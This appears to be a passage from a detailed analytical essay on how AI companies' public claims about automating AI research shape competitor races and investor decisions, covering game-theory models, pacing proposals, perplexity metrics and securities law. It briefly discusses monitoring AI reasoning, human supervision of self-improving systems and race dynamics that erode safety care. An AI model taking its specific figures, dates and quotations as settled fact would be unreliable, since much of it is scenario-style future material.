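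The speaker can't credibly report an exact number. Suppose b, the amount by which the speaker wants the listener to overestimate the number, is 0.1. A speaker whose number was 0.5 would claim 0.6, the listener would learn to subtract 0.1, and the speaker would then claim more. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker can credibly convey only broad ranges. When b is 0.1, the listener can learn at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. When b is 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

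If a company wants rivals to overestimate its progress towards an automated researcher, they can at best use its public target to tell whether it is "early" or "well along". OpenAI's target of March 2028 is far more precise than that, but rivals shouldn't treat the date as precise information about how the research is going.

The model leaves out two things that help listeners judge OpenAI's statement. First, the target date will eventually arrive, so the statement carries some risk for OpenAI. Second, OpenAI speaks to several audiences at once, and it may want investors to think an automated researcher is close while regulators think the research is under control. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that such conflicting incentives can make a public statement more believable than a private one.

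Research on product announcements starts with how customers behave. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), by Farrell and Garth Saloner, models a market where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Customers arrive over time, and a newcomer's product isn't ready yet. If the newcomer stays silent, customers buy the established product and its lead grows. If the newcomer announces early, some customers wait, and it may win a market it would otherwise have lost. Customers as a whole can end up worse off, because those who already bought the established product lose the benefit of a growing user base.

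People with rare skills choose between laboratories, and someone who expects OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher first has a reason to join OpenAI. Recruits also carry news between companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

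An announcement can also be a bluff. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao examined "vaporware", meaning products that arrive long after the promised date or never. They modelled a firm that names a date it doesn't expect to meet to deter competitors from developing something similar, and their data on software announcements suggested that some firms did this. OpenAI's 2025 livestream fits this pattern poorly, because a company trying to scare off competitors would sound certain, and Altman hedged heavily.

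### What knowledge does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build AI first. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, but more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely a disaster that ruins everyone. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to lose to another. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about one another's skill, or even about their own.

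In a simple model, two teams know each other's skill, and each gains nothing if the other wins. The model puts skill and care on the same scale, where care of 1 means no risk. A leader ahead by 0.8 can keep its care at 0.8 and still win, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can keep its care at only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. In this model, a measurement showing two laboratories nearly tied would be about the worst thing to publish.

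That result depends on the assumption that the fastest team always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also let luck affect who wins. In their model, openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive a lead is.

Both models also assume that what the teams learn is true. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener can't assume that, so an unverified claim should influence rivals less than a figure an outsider has checked.

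### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't estimate anything about real companies. Companies A and B compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits from the first automated researcher. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. A unit of effort costs company i an amount c_i, which is lower for a company with better tools. If each company does the best it can given what the other does, company i's effort is

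c_j × V / (c_i + c_j)²

where c_j is the other company's cost. If both costs are 1, each company exerts an effort of 0.25V.

Suppose A now announces that it has an automated research intern, and B concludes that A's cost has fallen to 0.5. B's optimal effort drops to 0.5V / 1.5², or about 0.22V, because B is now less likely to win.

But the announcement may also persuade B that automated research is worth more than it had thought. If B believes the prize is worth 2V, its effort rises to 0.44V, nearly twice the original level. With these costs, this effect outweighs the discouragement if the announcement raises B's estimate of the prize by more than 12.5%.

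This makes bluffing a poor bet for A. Suppose A's cost is still 1 and the prize is still V. Without the bluff, A expects a profit of 0.25V. That rises to 0.28V if the bluff only discourages B, but falls to 0.11V if it provokes B into an effort of 0.44V.

B's reaction also depends on where A stood before, because B tries hardest when the two companies have equal costs. If A had been behind, with a cost of 2, B's effort would be 0.22V, and news that A had caught up would raise it to 0.25V even if B's view of the prize stayed the same. If A had already been ahead, news that it had pulled further ahead would discourage B.

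Real companies can't adjust their effort this quickly. If a rival faces the two-year lag that Pichai described in Google's computing power, any response to OpenAI's 2025 livestream might appear mainly in its budgets for 2027 and later.

### The declarations in date order

The last column of this table lists public responses in which a rival company's leader cited the statement or acted on it. A dash means no such response is publicly known.

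| Date | Company | Declaration | Public response by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Amodei: powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | – |
| April 2025 | Meta | AI will write most of the code for Meta's AI work within 12 to 18 months | – |
| July 2025 | Meta | Its systems have begun "improving themselves" | – |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | AI will eventually improve itself and surpass people | – |
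| October 2025 | OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026, AI researcher by March 2028 | – |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei: AI may be one to two years from building its next generation alone | – |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Clark: 60% chance by the end of 2028 that AI can train its successor unaided | – |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | – |
| June 2026 | Sakana AI | New group to redesign AI development with AI | – |
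| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI | Intern target met | Amodei cites the essay that Pachocki published the same day |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei: AI's growing ability to build AI is the main cause of faster progress | Altman, Musk, Nadella and Hassabis back his call for pacing; OpenAI copies one commitment |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development | – |
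| October 2026 | Google | Brin: Google is getting onto the "RSI treadmill"; Pichai expects a year of acceleration | – |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Its threshold for faster AI progress is met | – |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement | – |
| 22 November 2026 | OpenAI | Pachocki: AI could help bring major advances in training methods as soon as 2027 | Microsoft publishes its own model's score on OpenAI's measure |
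| Late November 2026 | Meta | Wang: models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research | – |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei: AI may be able to build its successor in the near future | – |

Only three of the 18 declarations drew such a response from rivals, all of them since September 2026. The three were a proposal, an essay and a measurement. No company publicly changed its plans because OpenAI had named March 2028 as its target. The date may still have had an effect, since a company that sped up because of it would have little reason to say so.

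The "code red" that Altman declared at OpenAI in December 2025 shows what a strong response to a rival looks like. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, attributed it to Google's Gemini 3 model. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză?*, a Romanian report, Altman's memo postponed work on advertising, on agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. OpenAI was reacting to Google's growing number of users and to a product that had beaten its own on industry benchmarks, and Google had announced no date for automated research.

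Some statements show that companies pursue automated research because they fear falling behind, but not that a rival's declaration caused the fear. Zuckerberg cited the theory of an intelligence explosion, which is popular at other laboratories, as a reason for Meta's work on coding. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had to close the research loop to keep up. All three companies seem to expect large gains from automated research, but each could have reached that view from its own experiments.

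The rest of the record shows only the order of events. Anthropic published its autonomy index in the same month that OpenAI published its figures on agents, but Anthropic had already released a large set of internal data in June, so OpenAI is at least as likely to have been following Anthropic as the reverse. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's decision to slow its scaling with Meta's speed, but that doesn't show that Meta sped up because OpenAI had slowed down.

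Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, pointed out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Amodei was calling for restraint. The releases show that his call didn't stop Google, although Hassabis had supported it. They can't show that Google took advantage of the call, because it must have begun developing at least the first of these models before Amodei's September essay.

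### Calls to slow down

Companies can also use declarations to argue for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark wrote that it asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules that countries would require to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. IFP, the think tank Institute for Progress, identified three claims in the letter:

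1. Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.
2. Automating it would pose serious risks.
3. Building the option to pace the work is a good way to address those risks.

The first claim is itself a forecast, and it comes from people who see the work up close at several competing companies. That makes it harder to dismiss as one company's sales pitch, though many signatories presumably own shares in their employers. About a quarter of the signatories listed in late July were anonymous, which suggests that some thought it risky to sign publicly. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. The signatories ask only for the ability to slow down, so someone who thinks slowing down now would be a mistake could still sign the letter.

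Pachocki went further in his September essay, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. He also wrote that greatly accelerating deep learning research was not necessarily the right choice for researchers collectively, even though OpenAI was organising its own research around RSI. This is the position of company B in the worked example, which might prefer a slower race but would only lower its chance of winning by slowing down alone.

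Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that they are needed to defend against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Every rival can make the same argument, including about OpenAI's models.

Six days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to include authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. To support slowing down, Amodei cited a rival's warning, Pachocki's essay, as evidence that recursive self-improvement was starting across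 the industry.

The replies came quickly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that he added the next day that companies could begin without new laws or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Nadella and Hassabis also supported slower progress. But Altman committed OpenAI only to the step that Anthropic had already taken, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither he nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

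Zuckerberg was less supportive of a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry didn't need one and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay Muse over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, also disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Governments reacted much as rivals might. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had called for both cooperation and tighter controls on chip exports, so a Chinese company such as Alibaba had good reason to suspect that he wanted to slow the race while the Americans were ahead.

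American critics made a related objection. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a slowdown tends to keep the leader ahead. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish Amodei's motive, because a leader who slows down alone also has the most to lose.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, criticized Anthropic's June call for a way to slow development as "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company didn't plan to take. In economic terms, he was accusing Anthropic of cheap talk.

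That criticism became harder to make on 30 November, when Amodei delayed Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks. He wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. According to Parekh, the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability leads, to safety and security work.

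Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model can help to improve its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* pointed out that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, which would delay Anthropic more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made the same comparison by imagining six more generations of Claude before AI reached a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei proposed would add up to 12 to 18 months.

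Rivals can't see most of these steps. They can see that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but that may not reassure them, because a company that keeps its best model for itself can still use it for research once the 14 days are over, while its competitors can't test it.

### Where restricted computing power goes

OpenAI has published rare evidence on what a partial slowdown does inside an AI lab. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then compared how it allocated chips for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error.

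In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models started with about 25 of every 100 chips and other models with about 75. Astra-class models then lost about 15 and other models gained nearly 13, so the total fell by only about 2.

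OpenAI's restriction slowed work on Astra but barely reduced the computing power its researchers used. OpenAI called this "consistent with substitution" and said researchers had reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer devote to Astra. The data cover one week at one company, and the chips were not necessarily as productive on other work. Some of the work on other models may also have improved safety.

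For rivals, the finding means that a pause on one model sets back the announcing company less than it appears to, and so is weaker evidence that the company is willing to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because its researchers can keep using the previous model for the same work. An industry-wide limit on the most capable models would have the same problem unless it covered what companies do with the freed chips. OpenAI itself argued that discussions about the pace of progress should cover that question.

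Zuckerberg's suggestion that companies use most of their computing power to serve people addresses the problem more directly. If companies had to limit the share of chips they use for self-improvement, they couldn't get round the limit by moving chips from one research model to another. But someone would have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, since training a better coding assistant serves customers and also speeds up the company's own research.

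### A shared measure

Limits also require a measurement that can be compared across companies, and the companies don't yet have one. OpenAI reports agent-workdays per researcher, Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, and Google DeepMind reports the share of code changes that staff hand to an agent. A rival can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

A company that voluntarily reports its progress on recursive self-improvement gives its rivals information and is guaranteed nothing in return, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. OpenAI's September proposal to make these reports mandatory would remove that reason. If the law also specified what to measure, companies couldn't publish only the figures that make them look good.

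On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity as one such measure. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, the small unit of text or code that language models process, and a lower score is better. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 10 means the model has, in effect, narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely options.

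OpenAI published the logarithm of the number of equally likely options its models in effect choose among, measured on a fixed sample of company code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to about 0.76, the point at which OpenAI's models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the number of options fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

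Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that one possible condition he gave was developing an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning. He had warned in a September essay that this method was becoming less reliable.

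He acknowledged that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Almost at once, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is the clearest case so far of one company's disclosure leading a rival to disclose something comparable, though Microsoft works closely with OpenAI and was behind it on this measure, so it had little reason to keep its score secret.

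Perplexity would be hard to turn into a rule. Laboratories divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which affects their scores. Perplexity also misses whatever a model gains after pretraining, which can be a lot. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He inferred that most of OpenAI's progress since then came from later training and from teaching models to reason.

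A company could therefore respect a limit on perplexity and still make much more capable models. It could move chips barred from pretraining to later stages, much as chips moved from Astra to other models in August.

### Whether published progress calms a race or feeds it

People who think publication feeds a race can argue that it reveals more to rivals than companies intend. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that researchers' daily spending on agents, as charted by OpenAI, climbed steeply from late July. Willison (2026) guessed that this was when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If a blogger could make that inference in a day, a competitor could too. McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions to the METR study was based on the same worry.

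Publishing a target can also make the goal look more valuable to rivals. Amodei wrote in November that his strategy of setting an example works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic's example therefore leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thought this was a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

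One argument for publishing targets is that rivals will form beliefs anyway, often from worse information. In September, leaks about changes to Astra's architecture made it look as though OpenAI had given up more of its ability to monitor the model than it had. According to the LessWrong post *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us*, Pachocki hurried to correct the impression because competitors might otherwise have abandoned monitoring too.

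Accurate figures can also reduce a rival's fears. In the worked example, company B exerts effort of 0.44V if it thinks the prize is 2V. If a credible report convinces it that the prize is only V, its effort falls back to 0.22V. Google DeepMind's October finding that its research had not significantly accelerated might have this effect on a competitor who had heard only Brin's remarks about the treadmill.

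Pachocki's explanation of OpenAI's acceleration could also calm rivals. Exame reported that he attributed it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Amodei had written in September that AI's ability to build AI was the main driver of the industry's faster progress. Competitors will buy chips and hire researchers if they believe Pachocki, and hurry to automate if they believe Amodei. Both may be right about their own companies, but neither has published enough for a competitor to check.

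How rivals react depends on whether they had been overestimating or underestimating the company making the declaration. Google DeepMind's figures were lower than its leaders' language suggested, but METR's November study of Anthropic led researchers at the AI Futures Project to bring their forecasts forward. A competitor that read the same study may well have done the same. Anyone who supports publication mainly to calm the race is assuming that progress will turn out to be slower than people fear, and at Anthropic, in autumn 2026, it was faster than many had expected.

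The better argument for publication is that companies can't keep an agreement to slow down if none of them can tell whether the others are keeping it. Evaluators inside each company could check this by seeing the detailed measurements and reporting publicly only whether the company was within the agreed limit. Competitors would then learn much less about one another's methods and how close the race was than if every figure were published. Judging by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, they would take fewer risks as a result.

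## What the declarations tell investors

Investors read the same statements as rivals, but they have to judge how those statements affect a company's value. They can also sue if a company misled them when it sold them shares. How easily they can win depends on where the company made the statement. The range runs roughly from OpenAI's livestream of October 2025 to the prospectus (the legal document describing a share sale) that Anthropic published a year later for its first public offering. Both companies told investors that AI would take over much of the work of AI research.

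### OpenAI's dates and its restructuring

OpenAI held the livestream on the day it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It had previously capped what investors could earn, and the new structure gave them ordinary shares. That made a target like the automated AI researcher more valuable to them. An investor capped at ten times her money would have earned the same from a hundredfold rise in OpenAI's value as from a tenfold rise, but with ordinary shares she would earn more from the hundredfold rise.

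Altman also disclosed the $1.4 trillion of computing commitments that day, and said OpenAI would most likely go public because it would need so much capital. Some viewers were therefore future buyers of the shares, and the research dates gave them a reason to think the spending might pay off.

The dates can't explain what OpenAI was worth that day, though. Employees had sold shares earlier that month at a $500 billion valuation. On the day of the livestream, Microsoft valued its roughly 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies the same figure for the whole company. Large investors also see private documents before they invest, and OpenAI was already using these goals for internal planning, so some may have known the dates before the public did.

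OpenAI stayed private, so its valuation changed only when it negotiated a new deal. By late May 2026, Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's for the first time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

OpenAI filed confidential draft papers for its own listing in June, and Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reported that the company was expected to list by early 2027. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026. He cited AI safety and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Delaying a listing for safety would be a costly signal, but OpenAI might have waited anyway, because share prices were falling that autumn and other companies were also postponing their offerings.

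OpenAI's plan recasting its March 2028 target as an "internal belief" about what AI "may" be doing also dates from June. A lawyer preparing a company to sell shares would much prefer that wording to the target it set in October, though the timing may be a coincidence.

### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic began its listing on 1 June 2026 with a notice of two short paragraphs. The company said it had submitted a draft and had not set a price, and cited the rule that limits what a company may announce at that stage. It did not mention Claude or research. The full document became public on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November.

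In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is his paraphrase of a long legal text. In its June essay, Anthropic used "closing the loop" for a future stage in which agents could build and train models, and gave the date as "20XX?".

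The most revealing passage concerns Anthropic's safety threshold for a doubling of AI progress. Zinner compared the successive drafts:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to identify one in time in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not judged any current model to exceed it.
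- On 10 November, it wrote that "we have met this threshold", and dropped the line about current models.

Within 15 days, Anthropic went from a general warning to an admission and then to a declaration. It didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Two days after the last change, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so investors who read the amended prospectus learned of the decision before most people who follow the company's safety work.

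According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the 2 November version, Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a change to its safety policy to guarantee this. In their letter to investors, the founders accepted that safe development might require slowing the growth of AI's abilities, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

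Anthropic's plan to close the loop is in tension with its promise of human supervision. If it must close the loop to survive, and that means having agents build models themselves, then supervision could slow it down. Anthropic can reconcile the two by automating nearly all the work while people review the important steps. By Amdahl's law, the time people spend on review would then limit the speed of research, and a rival that reviewed less would have an advantage. Investors have to judge which commitment Anthropic would relax.

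### How the shares sold

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares from the company and its founders at $70 to $78 each. The next evening Anthropic set the price at $83, and the offering raised $81.3 billion from the sale of about 980 million shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that a further $26 billion of shares for business partners such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion.

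The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares acquired very little control. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Investors who think Anthropic is automating research too slowly or too quickly can sell their shares, but they can't force it to speed up or stop.

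The founders sold about 23.6 million shares, a small part of the offering, worth almost $2 billion at $83 each. Investors can infer little about the founders' views from this sale without knowing what fraction of their holdings they kept. Someone certain that AI would soon transform the company's value might prefer to keep every share, but people with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reasons to sell some of it whatever they expect.

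### Two sets of computing bills

Anthropic's prospectus contains much more detail about its spending than OpenAI's livestream did. Altman gave a total and a rough account of the capacity it would buy, whereas Anthropic had to publish a table of its obligations. According to *Anthropic's S-1* in the National Law Review, the table was blank in the initial confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the public version of 26 October. On 2 November Anthropic filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion. It also estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments, which it left out of the total because the contracts fix no amount.

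Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the figure from the 10 November version as $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest spread through 2045. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at an annual rate. The amount due in the year to September 2027 is therefore about equal to a year's revenue at that rate, before Anthropic pays its staff or any other expenses.

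An outsider can use these numbers to work out how Anthropic could pay the $70.7 billion. If its revenue doubled in a year and stayed there, about half of that revenue would be enough. The buyer could think this likely without believing in automated researchers. If growth stopped, Anthropic would need its savings, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion in the middle of 2026. Nobody could do the same calculation from Altman's $1.4 trillion, because he didn't say how much was due each year.

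### What a false statement would cost

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was false or misleading about something important when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

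Suppose the prospectus contained such a mistake and the shares were worth $50 when buyers sued. A buyer who had paid the offer price of $83 could claim up to $33 a share. A buyer who had paid $97.17 on the first day could also claim only $33, because the law doesn't count anything paid above the offer price. That buyer would also have to show that the shares came from the offering. If Anthropic proved that $20 of the fall came from a general market slump, the claim would drop to $13 a share. With 980 million shares sold at $83, the theoretical maximum is the entire $81.3 billion.

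OpenAI's livestream carried much less legal risk because OpenAI was private and not selling shares to the public. The main rule that applied was Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in buying or selling securities, including those of private companies. An investor suing under it has to show that OpenAI knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and that she relied on the statement when she bought or sold and lost money as a result. An investor who had seen OpenAI's confidential accounts would struggle to show that she relied on a remark in a livestream.

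| | OpenAI's livestream | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold OpenAI securities because of the statement | People who can trace their shares to the offering |
| Must they prove intent or recklessness? | Yes | No |
| Who else may have to pay | Individuals who took part in the fraud | Directors, people who signed the filing, and the banks |
| Does the 1995 protection for forecasts apply? | No, because OpenAI was private | No, because it was an initial public offering |

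The last row concerns the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects Alphabet when its chief executive makes a forecast on an earnings call. The act covers forward-looking statements only by companies that already file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes statements connected with an initial public offering. The usual justification is that buyers can't judge a new company's forecast against its past ones, and that companies are most tempted to exaggerate when they first sell shares to the public.

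Anthropic could use the 1995 protection for forecasts it made after its shares began trading. Amodei can now predict powerful AI with roughly the same legal protection as Pichai, if he is careful and doesn't know the prediction is false.

A company without that protection still has some defences. US courts accept that specific, prominent warnings can make a forecast harmless, since a reasonable reader would consider both. They also treat opinions differently from facts. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

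That decision may help explain Anthropic's careful wording of 10 November. The company separated its determination from "what we have observed from current models", so a buyer can't later complain that the sentence implied a measured result. But the company would have a problem if it had no serious forecasts to support the sentence.

Courts also ignore vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. Saini and Wang quote Anthropic's belief that abundant AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", and a lawsuit over that statement would probably fail. Altman's "legitimate AI researcher" and the "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter are probably just as safe. Companies therefore have a reason to choose the language that tells investors least. But a court could test Anthropic's statement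 "We have met this threshold", because the company defined the threshold in a published policy.

### Why the prospectus deserves more weight, and how much more

A factual claim in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than the same claim on a livestream, because lawyers and bankers have checked it and may have to pay if they missed an error. SEC staff also read the drafts and can ask a company to substantiate its claims, but they don't vouch for the answers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

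The threat of a lawsuit also does less than it might seem to deter exaggerated claims about research. If an exaggeration had raised the offer price by $5, Anthropic would have gained about $4.8 billion on the 956 million new shares it sold. If the truth came out and the shares fell by $5, buyers could recover roughly that amount, leaving the company where it started apart from its legal bills and damaged reputation. If the chance of discovery were only one in three, the exaggeration would be profitable on average unless those other costs were large. Auditors can find an overstated sale fairly easily, but an overstated rate of research progress is hard to detect, especially when the company can remove the most informative evidence before publication, as with METR's study.

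So the prospectus is most reliable on claims that someone will eventually be able to check, such as Anthropic's revenue and computing costs. It is less reliable on the speed of research, and least reliable on what future models will do.

### Warnings are cheap to add

The legal incentives are different for the section on risks. A company may be sued for leaving out a danger that later arises, but it usually loses nothing by listing one that never does, so lawyers include almost everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

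Anthropic's list is long even by that standard. It fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28%), while SpaceX's fills 38 of more than 250 (at most about 15%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's list ranges from the loss of key staff to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It includes the possibility that AI-built models will reproduce flaws from earlier models in ways that are hard to detect, and that progress will outpace Anthropic's ability to evaluate new models.

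An investor who took each of these warnings as a prediction would badly overestimate the danger. The list includes existential risk, which shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought a court might one day ask about it, but not how likely the company thinks such a catastrophe is.

Changes in the warnings from one draft to the next are more informative. A company can get into legal trouble by describing a risk as possible after it has materialised. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet over risk disclosures that left out a privacy flaw it allegedly knew about in its social network, Google+. Anthropic replaced a warning that it "may not identify" an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one, and changed "may imminently meet" to "have met". The new sentences described events, and the company had a legal reason to make the changes as soon as the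 old wording was out of date.

### Whether the targets raise valuations

Anthropic's valuation rose more than eightfold in 14 months, from $183 billion when investors bought shares in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Over the same period, it published increasingly strong statements about AI doing its research. Those statements may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

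Revenue growth alone could explain the whole rise in Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of "over $5 billion" at the time of its September 2025 round, according to the table of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, by the research firm AllMind. By the third quarter of 2026 the annual rate was about $67 billion, up to 13 times as much. Investors therefore paid as much as 37 times annual revenue in 2025, but only about 22 times in the offering and about 26 times at the first day's closing price.

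If declarations about automated research had persuaded investors that Anthropic's future was much brighter than its sales suggested, its multiple should have risen, other things being equal. The multiple fell, but interest rates also rose, and investors normally pay a lower multiple as growth slows. Mowshowitz calculated that revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which he considered slow for Anthropic. Without the declarations, the multiple might have fallen further.

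The events of the final weeks are even harder to separate.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did or disclosed | What investors paid or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Raised $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Mid-October | Showed some investors financial details | From about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week |
| 2 November | Published third-quarter results; "may imminently meet" the threshold | |
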